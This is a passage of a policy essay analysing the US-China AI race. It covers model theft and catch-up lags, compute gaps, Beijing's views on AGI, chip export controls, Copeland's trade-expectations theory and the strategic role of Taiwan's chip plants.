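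Research is different because it has no fixed end. The leading state does ten times as many experiments, so it will usually build a better model first and regain its lead. How quickly that lead grows depends on how much the extra experiments help. Ten times as many experiments rarely bring ten times the progress, since many repeat or barely improve on others. If the speed of progress rises with the square root of compute, the leading state moves about 3.2 times as fast. In six months, the lagging state makes as much progress as its rival makes in 1.9 months, so it ends up 4.1 months behind.

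Another theft would close the gap again. If the lagging state steals the latest weights every *T* months and its own research moves at a fraction *r* of the leader's speed, its lag peaks at (1 − *r*)*T* just before each theft. The table shows this peak under different assumptions, and the lag after three years if the state steals only once.

| Assumption | *r* | Theft every 6 months | Theft every 12 months | One theft, after 3 years |
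|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the compute, progress proportional to compute | 0.10 | 5.4 months | 10.8 months | 32.4 months |
| 10 times the compute, square-root rule | 0.32 | 4.1 months | 8.2 months | 24.6 months |
| 5 times the compute, square-root rule | 0.45 | 3.3 months | 6.6 months | 19.9 months |

If a lagging state steals its rival's models regularly, its lag can never exceed the time between thefts, however little compute it has. A single theft reduces the lag temporarily, but the gap then grows to well over a year and a half in every row of the table. A lagging state would therefore need lasting access to its rival's models, and one discovery could end that access. The table assumes that the leader improves at a steady pace. If progress sped up sharply, even a four-month lag could be dangerous.

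Delaney's objection is strongest if the lagging state wants to compete with the leader in every field. A fast follower may only need to avoid domination. For a nuclear power, that mostly means protecting its weapons and the systems that control them, which is more like the job that took eight days than an endless research race. But the leader could use its extra copies to keep looking for new ways to attack, so the defender's job might never be finished either.

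### How large is the real gap in compute?

The United States has about five times as much high-end AI compute as China, by Elbaum's figures, and export controls help to maintain this advantage. War on the Rocks reports that China is building fewer AI data centres than the United States, and that many of them reportedly stand unused. In the same September 2025 interview, published by 80,000 Hours, Toner rejected the claim that China would supply the United Arab Emirates with chips if the United States refused to. She said China was struggling to meet its own demand and could not possibly match the reported American offer of hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips.

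National compute totals may exaggerate the gap that matters for research, because America's compute is divided among several competing companies. If four companies split it equally and China put all its chips into a single project, each American company would have only 1.25 times as much compute as the Chinese project. But China's companies also compete with one another, and Washington could pool American chips if it saw a Chinese national project as a serious threat.

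A shortage of data-centre chips also affects some uses of AI much more than others. Toner points out that drones and other military equipment use much smaller chips. China could therefore put AI into many weapons without large data centres. But a drone can't run a frontier model, so the shortage would still limit how many copies of a stolen model China could run to plan operations, analyse intelligence or design new weapons.

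A lack of compute becomes less of an obstacle to matching any particular model as time passes. Toner observes that the first system to reach a new level of ability takes an enormous amount of compute, and that later ones need much less. If the requirement halves every eight months, a state with a fifth of its rival's compute could train an equivalent model after about 19 months, and one with a tenth after about 27. Chinese companies have generally needed much less time than this. This may be partly because American companies don't put all their compute into training a single model, and because Chinese companies have distillation and a growing stock of chips. Stealing the weights would remove the wait, but by the time a state could have trained the stolen model itself, the leader would have better ones.

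### From a better model to a stronger state

A follower also has more time if, as Mueller assumes, a new model takes years to spread through the economy and the armed forces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2023 study by Ding and Dafoe, who looked at earlier technologies with many uses and concluded that a country was unlikely to turn AI advances into military dominance quickly.

Toner's account of the American armed forces shows why adoption can be slow. She says they very much want AI but have trouble buying it, building it and introducing it on a large scale. Their testing methods don't suit systems that can give different answers to the same question. She mentions a CSET case study of a military AI project that succeeded, which the study presents as an exception. The project needed leaders who understood the technology, military operations and government contracting rules, and few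 people know all three.

Suppose the leading state needs three years to deploy a new model throughout its armed forces, and a follower steals the model one year after the leader trains it. If the follower also needs three years, the leader has the full military benefit to itself for only one year, starting two years after the theft. If the follower needs only two years, both states get the full benefit at the same time. A follower that adopts AI quickly can therefore take longer to develop or steal it without giving the leader a longer military advantage.

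China may be such a follower. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China could already be years ahead in using AI, citing its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. CNAS (2025), another American think tank, expects the largest long-term gains to go to countries that can spread AI through society, even if others build the best models. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) likewise describes the competition as a marathon to adopt AI. All three advocate changes to American policy, and success in ports and hospitals is only indirect evidence about China's armed forces. Still, if they are right, a Chinese government could worry less about who trains the best model first.

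Slow adoption offers much less protection against hacking. A model that can break into computer networks doesn't need new factories, and a government could use it within days of getting it to run. Toner also thinks armed forces may hand more decisions to AI so they can act faster than an enemy, which could shorten the delay in other areas. A lagging state that feared a sudden attack on its networks could not count on years to respond. It would quickly need a model of similar ability to find its own weaknesses before the attacker did, and stealing the leader's might be the fastest way to get one.

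## Do the governments that are behind expect to catch up?

Chinese leaders talk as though they expect China to keep up in AI, but seldom as though superintelligence will settle the rivalry with the United States. They may be calm because they are confident China can keep up, or because they doubt that AGI is near or would be decisive. To tell which, it helps to ask separately whether they expect AGI, whether they think coming second would be a disaster, and whether they expect to close the gap.

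### Does Beijing expect AGI?

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, sets national priorities through 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, about five times as many as five years earlier. AGI gets part of one sentence, which says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* describes this as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. But the cautious verb "explore" suggests that Beijing is not yet convinced that training ever larger models is the only route to more general AI. It may also be reluctant to build a national strategy around a contested concept.

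The sentence may not be about AGI. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean AI that is useful for many purposes. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* argued for this weaker translation and pointed out that the term has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Another replied that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan, and that officials' promotions usually depend on the priorities in five-year plans. A third thought that a government that understood AGI would have given it more than half a sentence in 140 pages.

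Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the 15th Five-Year Plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose companies had built seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* says that much of the plan's wording on AI comes almost unchanged from the AI Plus initiative of August 2025, a programme for spreading AI through the economy. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that improves factories, hospitals, laboratories and public services, and are not trying to achieve AGI. He added that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about achieving it.

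Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues instead that the Party sees frontier research and widespread use of AI as supporting each other, so its enthusiasm for applications is not evidence that it ignores AGI. The paper cites a 2018 Politburo session at which Xi Jinping presented frontier breakthroughs as a source of national power. Beijing and several provinces began their own AGI initiatives from 2020, and the AI Plus plan then set targets linked to AGI.

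Some Chinese researchers see applications as a route to AGI. American Affairs describes a school of thought called embodied AI, which holds that machines will become generally intelligent by acting in the physical world, as robots and self-driving cars do. Its supporters tend to believe that larger language models will not become generally intelligent. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes local AGI projects that expose AI to real-world problems. An official who believes in embodied AI could expect AGI and still be relaxed about an American lead in language models. According to American Affairs, though, the most influential view in China is probably that AI is a general-purpose technology, much like electricity.

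In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes uses four interpretations of China's approach to judge whether and how far it is pursuing AGI. He concludes that the approach is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one. This seems the safest reading of the evidence. Chan's account fits the national documents better than the Jamestown Foundation's does, but those documents are mostly about economic policy and would probably not mention a secret programme.

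### Would coming second be a disaster?

VandeHei writes that both countries agree that whoever has the most powerful AI will hold power, set global standards and win the coming decades economically and militarily. He doesn't attribute this view to any Chinese official. In a July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi suggested a different view. He compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). Those inventions made the countries that used them well much richer and stronger, but none gave its inventor permanent control over everyone else. Xi also said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

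Xi was speaking to foreign guests, and a leader who feared American domination would have good reason to hide that fear, as Stalin did in 1946. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, thought in 2025 that Beijing had no settled view. He wrote in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that Chinese officials certainly knew the American argument about decisive strategic advantage but had probably not thought through its full implications.

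Chinese officials became more visibly worried in 2026, after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Li Yan is a senior official at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank attached to the Ministry of State Security. In *AI’s Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026), she complained that Anthropic had created "an exclusive AI club". She warned of grave threats to national security if other countries shut China out of advanced models, computing resources and technical standards.

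In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials saw Claude Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and asked why China could not use it even for ordinary purposes. In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, publicly named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He did not accuse anyone of having used either model against China.

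This alarm is real but has little to do with AGI. The minister listed six major risks, beginning with threats to China's political system, such as hostile groups using AI to spread rumours cheaply. *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that he also warned that countries ahead in AI could cite national security to restrict technology and could monopolise industry standards. A country can suffer all of these serious harms and remain a great power. Li's claim that leading models give their owners a near-monopoly on "digital sovereignty" is closer to the American fear of lasting dominance.

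Beijing's known responses have been mild. According to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, which summarises the Bloomberg report, officials had no immediate plans to act against American AI companies but were drafting sanctions and trade restrictions in case Washington acted first against Chinese ones. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* says such penalties would barely hurt Anthropic, because it does not operate in China. Stokes notes that Xi and President Trump discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. None of this rules out covert sabotage, which a government would not announce.

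### Does Beijing expect to close the gap?

Leaders of Chinese AI companies have spoken openly about their disadvantages. In January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu, the company now known as Z.ai, held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. When asked how likely a Chinese company was to overtake the leading American companies within three to five years, Justin Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance below 20%. "And I think 20 percent is already very optimistic," he added, as quoted by Liu in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*.

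Lin's estimate covers only China's chance of overtaking. He could consistently give China a one-in-five chance of taking the lead and a nine-in-ten chance of remaining less than a year behind. A warning from Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, is more relevant to whether China can stay close behind. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that he said the gap might be widening. Executives at the summit blamed a shortage of compute, since American infrastructure is 10 to 100 times larger.

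These warnings came six months before Moonshot released Kimi K3, which convinced some American analysts that China was only weeks behind. Executives who want more government money or easier access to chips also have a reason to stress the shortage. Still, they know the state of Chinese AI better than almost anyone, and they presumably tell officials similar things in private.

Government documents and state media sound more confident. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers noticed an air of confidence in the new five-year plan. One of them, Meicen Sun, recalled that five years earlier Chinese policymakers still felt they were catching up and did not want to fall too far behind. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. A month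 earlier, the state-run Global Times reported experts' claims that American calls to slow AI development were an attempt to contain China, driven by anxiety as China closed the gap (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Such articles show what the Party wants people to believe, which may not be what its leaders expect.

Spending is harder to fake. Chan compares China's effort to build its own chip industry to the Manhattan Project. A government probably wouldn't spend on that scale if it thought it had already lost, or that the race would be over before the new factories opened. China's leaders can also expect some of their advantages to grow. VandeHei cites an estimate that China will add almost six times as much electricity-generating capacity as the United States over the next five years, and electricity is the main constraint on new American data centres.

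Beijing seems less concerned about its companies' dependence on American models. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, observes that Chinese leaders have not pressed AI companies to change how they train models the way they have pressed them to use Chinese chips. If they feared losing the benefits of distillation, they would probably want the companies to prepare for that loss. They may believe that the companies can manage without distillation, or that Washington cannot stop it.

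This evidence suggests that Chinese leaders expect to stay fairly close behind in AI models for the next few years and hope to do better once China makes enough good chips. Staying close behind would be enough for a fast follower if AI advances gradually.

### Confidence or disbelief?

None of this shows that Beijing is calm because it is confident of catching up. Rendall and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that superintelligence is still only theoretical, and that policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This complacency could make them careless about AI escaping human control, but it may also make preventive war less likely. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence.

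A small change to the earlier worked example shows why the distinction matters. In that example, an open strike was worthwhile if 20(1 − *p*) was above 15, and covert sabotage if 10(1 − *p*) was above 2, where *p* was the chance of catching up in time. The example assumed that the leading state was on course for AI that could give it lasting dominance. If the lagging state's leaders instead assign this a probability *d*, the expected benefit is 20*d*(1 − *p*) for an open strike and 10*d*(1 − *p*) for covert sabotage.

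| Government | *d* | *p* | Benefit of a strike (cost 15) | Benefit of sabotage (cost 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, before a breakthrough | 0.15 | 0.10 | 2.7 | 1.35 |
| Confident, before a breakthrough | 0.90 | 0.85 | 2.7 | 1.35 |
| Sceptical, after a breakthrough | 1 | 0.10 | 18 | 9 |
| Confident, after a breakthrough | 1 | 0.85 | 3 | 1.5 |

The sceptical government thinks it would never catch up but doubts there is anything to fear. The confident one takes the danger seriously and expects to match its rival. At first, both see the same small benefit in attacking and leave their rival alone, so an outsider watching only for attacks could not tell them apart. Then a dramatic American advance convinces both that decisive AI is coming. The sceptical government would now gain from either kind of attack, and most from sabotage. The confident one would still gain from neither, unless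 the advance has also shaken its belief that it can catch up.

The numbers are invented, but writers on the subject expect something similar. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk war if its rival's AI was plainly improving itself very quickly, which is also when disbelief would be hardest to maintain. Triolo warns that Beijing might then act against Taiwan, where the most advanced American AI chips are made, in a way it would not otherwise have considered. Chinese policy can also change quickly. Trivium China notes that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, became popular only a few months before the new five-year plan but were still included.

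Scepticism could also prevent an attack, because a government might change its mind too late to launch one. Delaney suggests that China might be working on other kinds of AI when American superintelligence takes it by surprise.

### What would tell the two explanations apart?

If leaders thought that AI would soon decide the balance of power, they would probably stop companies from publishing the weights of frontier models, since rivals and enemies could download them. Xi instead encouraged open source in his July speech, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and announced that it would publish the weights. This suggests that he doubts AI will soon be decisive, but he could believe it will be and still favor open models, because they spread Chinese influence and American companies may have little to learn from a model weaker than their own.

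Another sign is whether the state pools its resources. A government that expected decisive AI and meant to follow closely would want a large share of its chips in one place, ready to run whatever its companies built or its spies stole. China has not visibly done this. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on it in 2025 alone. The Wire China concludes that the race to AGI is really between American companies, with China used as the justification. But low spending is ambiguous evidence, because Chinese companies have less money and cannot buy all the chips they want.

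The reaction to Mythos offers some support for both explanations. Officials took a threat seriously once they could see what a model did to software, as one would expect of people who are sceptical of forecasts but not of demonstrations. Li proposed that China develop technology it controls itself, which is how a country responds when it believes it can follow.

Beijing's future behaviour should be more revealing. Setting a date for matching a particular American capability, as Stalin's scientists did for the bomb, would suggest confidence. So would a calm response to an American breakthrough that Chinese experts openly accepted as a step towards superintelligence. Restrictions on publishing weights or on foreign travel by leading researchers would show that Chinese leaders had begun to take decisive AI seriously, but not whether they expected to match it. If those restrictions came with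 threats over Taiwan or American data centres, Beijing had probably been calm before because it did not believe AI could be decisive.

For now, China's restraint probably has more to do with its leaders doubting that any country will make a sudden, decisive leap in AI than with their confidence in catching up. They have said a great deal about using AI but very little about what would happen if another country alone had superintelligence. Confidence may still matter, because officials who expect to stay within months of the United States have little reason to examine such frightening scenarios closely. Outsiders cannot measure how strongly the leaders hold either belief, and the leaders may disagree among themselves.

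### Russia, Iran and North Korea

A state far behind has little hope of catching up through its own research. Delaney therefore thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, but he cites no case of Russia acting on this motive.

Russia might also choose not to act. A short delay would mainly help China, so Russia would risk American retaliation for the benefit of a partner it may not fully trust. If Moscow expects China to stay close behind the United States in AI, Russia can rely on Beijing to prevent American dominance.

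China is also offering other countries access to AI. In his July speech, Xi promised to set up new AI application centres with the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and BRICS, which both include Russia and Iran. Together with downloadable Chinese models, this help could give these countries a reason to expect a tolerable future without catching up on their own, though it would also leave them dependent on China.

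The three countries differ in how much they have to fear. Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons, which, if Fearon is right, would protect them even from a state with superintelligence. Iran has none, so it is more exposed to a stronger enemy, but it also has fewer ways to reach data centres in the United States. Nuclear states that are losing ground might try to protect their weapons instead of attacking a rival's AI. Rendall and colleagues note that such states might be drawn to automating launch decisions, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Automation would spare the data centres but make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

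Proving that any of these states attacked to slow AI would require evidence of that aim as well as of the damage. North Korean hackers, for example, are best known for stealing money, and a theft from an AI company might also be for money. Covert sabotage is even harder to recognise, because a spoiled training run can look like an ordinary technical failure.

Iran openly bombed Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, but AI was not clearly the target. In the wider conflict, Iran had other reasons to hit American property and the Gulf economies that depend on it. The data centres served customers in the region, and American companies train their leading models mostly in the United States, so the attack could have done little to delay AGI. But it showed that a state at war will treat commercial data centres as targets. Whatever Iran's leaders think about superintelligence, an American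 company that builds large training centres in the Gulf would be putting them within range of a country that has already attacked data centres there.

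## What happens if export controls and secrecy make catching up harder?

Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power outside China, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Washington restricted this kind of access a week before the story appeared. American companies have also become better at blocking distillation, and Anthropic kept one of its strongest models from the public. Such measures could weaken China's restraint if that restraint depends even partly on expecting to catch up.

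### American limits on China's compute

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department imposed its first broad controls on exports of AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, interpreted the aim as strangling the Chinese AI industry. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since tightened the controls, with several reversals. The table lists some of the main changes, based on a guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and accounts in The Cairo Review and by Pham and Scholten (2026) in *The Chain of Peace*.

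| Date | Change | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines | tighter |
| October 2023 | more technologies covered, new performance thresholds | tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide chip licences and controls on some model weights | none, as Washington decided in May not to enforce it |
| April 2025 | ban on sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China | tighter |
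| July 2025 | end of restrictions on chip design software | looser |
| January 2026 | case-by-case review of sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 | looser |
| November 2026 | licences for chips that Chinese companies use remotely | tighter |

Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that before January 2026, US officials' default was to refuse applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. By June they had cleared sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* notes that these sales help China build better frontier models.

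Chinese companies could also use chips they couldn't import by renting them over the internet from data centres abroad, which the institute calls a path of least resistance. In guidance from May 2026, BIS (2026) said that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with headquarters in China, even outside the country. But a company that rents chips never takes delivery of them. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote use, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

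The rule of 19 November 2026 regulates the sale of the chips instead. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant compute to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo, including Russia. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so a data centre could offer Chinese customers roughly 760 of them without a licence, far too few to train a frontier model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

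Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, or they risk losing access to future chips. Sellers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American, because officials fear chips will leak from there to China. BIS (2026) says the purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are already looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones.

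### Distillation, withheld models and theft

The same story contains early evidence that defences against distillation work. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. One source blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards at American companies, and thought the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. But on 23 November Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters. The company claims that a new design lets this model match others three or four times as large. So losing access to American models may slow a Chinese company without stopping it.

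A developer can prevent distillation altogether by not selling the model. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in this way, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because of the model's hacking ability. Elbaum wants the American government to delay releases for military reasons too. He proposes that the Pentagon place staff inside AI companies to spot important advances early, and that it pay the companies to give the armed forces exclusive use of those advances for a period. An executive order had already created a voluntary framework for the government to see some frontier models up to 30 days before release. Elbaum reckons that new models arrive every four to six months, so a longer delay would let the United States launch the next generation by the time a rival had copied the last.

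These delays add to a follower's lag, although comparisons of public models don't show the increase. During a delay, a follower can copy a model only by stealing it, and better security at AI companies would make theft harder too.

### How slower releases affect the lag

Moonshot's estimate is of the time between its own releases, not the lag. Suppose each major Moonshot model comes within two months of the frontier at release, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. If Moonshot releases one every six months and nobody else in China does better, the lag varies between two and eight months. With one release a year, it varies between two and fourteen months.

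The outlook is much worse for China if Moonshot would need a year to make the progress it now makes in six months. Moonshot would then fall another six months behind every year, and the Chinese government might well conclude that China would never catch up. The estimate fits either interpretation, and Moonshot has a reason to exaggerate its troubles if it hopes for help from Beijing. Still, the estimate suggests that rented chips matter more than Elbaum allows when he argues that they cannot match the scale of domestic data centres.

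Slower AI progress in China would also hurt countries such as Russia and Iran, because the Chinese models they can download would be further from the frontier, and neither country could do much about it.

### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

Political scientists have long studied how dependent states behave when they expect to lose access to something they need. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, Jack Snyder's review of a book by Dale Copeland, summarises the two main traditions. Liberals hold that trade promotes peace by making war more expensive. Realists reply that relying on others makes a state vulnerable, and that it may try to escape this vulnerability by seizing the resources and markets it needs.

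Copeland argues that trade's effect on the risk of war depends on whether leaders expect the trade to continue. A state that expects it to continue can grow rich and strong by trading, so it has good reason to stay peaceful. A state that expects to be cut off foresees economic and then military decline, and it may decide to fight while it is still strong. Current trade is therefore a poor guide to the risk of war. The theory is a version of the preventive motive in which the feared decline comes from losing access to foreign goods.

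*When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland, 2022) uses Japan as its main example. From 1880 to 1930 Japan accepted growing dependence on foreign trade because it expected the trade to last. In the 1930s France, Britain and the United States closed more of their markets, and Japan tried to secure its supplies by dominating its neighbours. This made Japan look more aggressive and gave Britain and the United States further reasons to restrict its imports. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and Japan went to war that December.

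Copeland thought advanced chips were China's equivalent of oil in 2022. He wrote that China depended on Taiwan for more than 90% of its high-tech chips, and that its entire ability to catch up with the United States depended on getting them. He thought that if Chinese officials suspected Washington might cut off the supply, they might decide to take the island before their economy declined. He cited a prominent Chinese economist who had said in June 2022 that China should seize Taiwan's chip plants if Washington imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

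A simple projection shows why expected access to compute matters more than present access. Suppose the leading state has five times as much compute as the lagging state and doubles its compute every year. The table shows how many times as much compute the leading state would have under three assumptions about the lagging state.

| Lagging state's compute | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
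|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops growing | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| doubles every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| triples every year | 5 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

All three states are equally far behind today, but only the one whose compute has stopped growing has reason to give up hope of catching up. If Copeland is right, that state is the most likely to use force.

The same reasoning applies to access to models. A Chinese company that distils American models today has little reason to feel confident about the long term if it expects American companies to shut it out next year. But a ban on chips or models works more slowly than an oil embargo. Ships use up oil, and Japan's reserves would have lasted perhaps two years. A data centre keeps running after chip imports stop, and a distilled model keeps its capabilities. China would fall behind gradually, which would give Beijing more time to find an alternative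 to war.

### Objections to Copeland

Washington imposed the oil embargo after years of Japanese expansion, so Japan's poor trade prospects were partly a result of its own aggression. Copeland himself describes how Japanese aggression and trade restrictions reinforced each other, but this makes it hard to separate the embargo's effect on Japan's decision to attack from the effect of its existing ambitions.

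Leaders' expectations are also hard to observe, which makes it easy to use them to explain a war after it starts. Russia was selling Europe about 40% of its natural gas when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Copeland suggests that Putin expected Europe to keep buying, but also feared that new gas fields in Ukraine would weaken Russia's influence over Ukraine and Europe. He therefore attributes the invasion partly to confidence about trade and partly to pessimism. Both explanations may be true, but because the theory can explain a war with either, testing it requires independent evidence of what leaders believed.

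Pham and Scholten object that Copeland's theory fits simple goods better than chips. A conqueror can pump oil from a captured field, but making advanced chips takes machines, software and chemicals from many countries. They argue that the kind of goods a state trades matters more than the amount, and that conquest is pointless when the goods depend on such a network.

Events since 2022 partly test the theory. Copeland published his essay that August, urging Washington to reassure Beijing that it would keep getting chips from Taiwan. Two months later the United States restricted China's access to the most advanced ones. In the four years since, China has imposed its own export controls on rare earths and other minerals, invested heavily in chipmaking and found ways around the American rules. It has not attacked Taiwan or, as far as anyone has shown publicly, sabotaged American AI. This is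 evidence against a strong form of the theory, in which any serious restriction makes war likely. It is weaker evidence against Copeland's own version, because China could still buy ordinary chips, rent advanced ones and expect to make better ones at home, so its expectations may have worsened without collapsing.

### Do controls make an attack more likely?

The case against export controls is that they could make a temporary lag permanent. Triolo argued in The Cairo Review that they raise the risk of conflict between the United States and China, including over Taiwan. In the earlier worked example, an open strike was worthwhile only for a state that put its chance of catching up below 25%, so controls that cut a government's estimate from 40% to 20% would give it a reason to attack.

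Supporters of controls answer that a rival with less compute is also less dangerous. If weaker AI cut the strike's chance of success in the same example from 40% to 30%, attacking would not be worthwhile even for a state with no hope of catching up. But chip controls probably wouldn't have this effect. China's missiles don't need the newest AI chips, and neither do agents who cut cables or bribe employees. The controls would do more to limit attacks that depend on advanced AI, such as hacking with many copies of a strong model.

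Most defenders of export controls care more about what the leading state gains than about preventive attack. After the second round of controls, a CNAS comment (2023) called an edge in advanced chips "absolutely essential" to American leadership in AI. CSIS argues that sparing China's civilian companies would not work, because Beijing makes sure that its armed forces can use the best commercial AI. Triolo disputes this, saying that the companies building China's most advanced models have little or no connection with the military, and that no government would let military contractors send sensitive data to a rented data centre abroad.

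Some defenders also hope that a large lead will make AI safer, because a company a year ahead of its rivals can spend six months testing a dangerous model and still be first. This works only if the leader uses the time for safety, which American companies competing with one another may be reluctant to do. Triolo adds that the controls have blocked work on common safety rules, which would need China's agreement. He points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and now a strong supporter of controls, warned in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

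Other supporters expect isolation to make China negotiate. In a passage that Triolo quotes, they hope to leave adversaries "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". In Copeland's terms, such an offer could lead China to expect renewed access instead of permanent exclusion. But China would have to believe that a much stronger United States would still honour the bargain, which is the commitment problem again.

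The critics seem right that controls strengthen the motive to attack, and the defenders have not shown that controls reduce the ability to attack by as much. The effect has probably been small so far, because Chinese leaders appear to doubt that AI will suddenly decide the balance of power. A government with those doubts will treat the loss of chips mainly as economic harm. The danger would be greater if a breakthrough ended those doubts after controls had already destroyed China's hope of catching up.

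American policy has also changed too often for Beijing to be sure what rules it will face. Officials who watched Washington relax its rules in January 2026 and tighten them in November might reasonably expect another reversal. Pham and Scholten consider such swings harmful because they waste the time that controls are supposed to gain. But the swings may also give a worried Chinese leader a reason to wait rather than attack.

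### Can China make the chips itself?

Controls might also restore the expectation of catching up by pushing China to build a chip industry that Washington can't cut off. Beijing wanted such an industry long before the 2022 controls, but Chinese companies had less reason to buy domestic chips while they could get better ones from abroad.

China has progressed faster than the designers of the controls expected. Chipmakers name each generation by a size in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. The 2022 controls were meant to hold China at 14 to 16 nanometres, but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* calls this the most dramatic sign that Washington had underestimated China's ability to work around technical limits. The 2022 rule also did not account for combining large numbers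 of weaker chips, which is very inefficient but can still train a strong model.

The next generations of chips are harder to make because they require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print tiny circuit patterns with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the Dutch government doesn't allow it to sell them to China. Chinese engineers are working on their own version, but Pham and Scholten report serious problems with reliability, large-scale production and the share of chips that come out usable. They cite credible assessments that a working Chinese machine will not exist before 2030. Huawei's revenue from AI chips has grown rapidly, but the United States still has a large lead in total compute.

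A Chinese leader who expects good domestic chips in the early 2030s can wait for them if he thinks AI will become decisive later than that, but they will come too late to reassure him if he expects it to become decisive in 2028. Export controls could therefore be most dangerous in the years after they start to hurt China and before Chinese production can replace the imports they blocked.

Cold War experience suggests that the controls will leak in the meantime. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and its growing list of restricted goods weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. According to the paper, today's controls are similarly porous, and China is better at evading controls than the Soviet Union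 was. Leaks undermine the controls, but they also help preserve China's confidence that it can catch up.

### Would losing Taiwan's chips make a war there cheaper?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips, including those that train American AI models. Beijing claims Taiwan and had reasons to consider war over it long before superintelligence became a concern. Chip controls could affect that decision by changing what Beijing would gain by capturing TSMC's plants, what it would lose if a war destroyed them, and how much their destruction would hurt the United States.

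Capturing TSMC's plants would probably gain China very little. The most advanced production lines need ASML's machines, which contain German lasers and optics. They also need design software that comes mostly from American companies, and speciality chemicals from Japan. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force". ASML and TSMC reportedly have a way to disable the machines remotely if an invader takes the plants.

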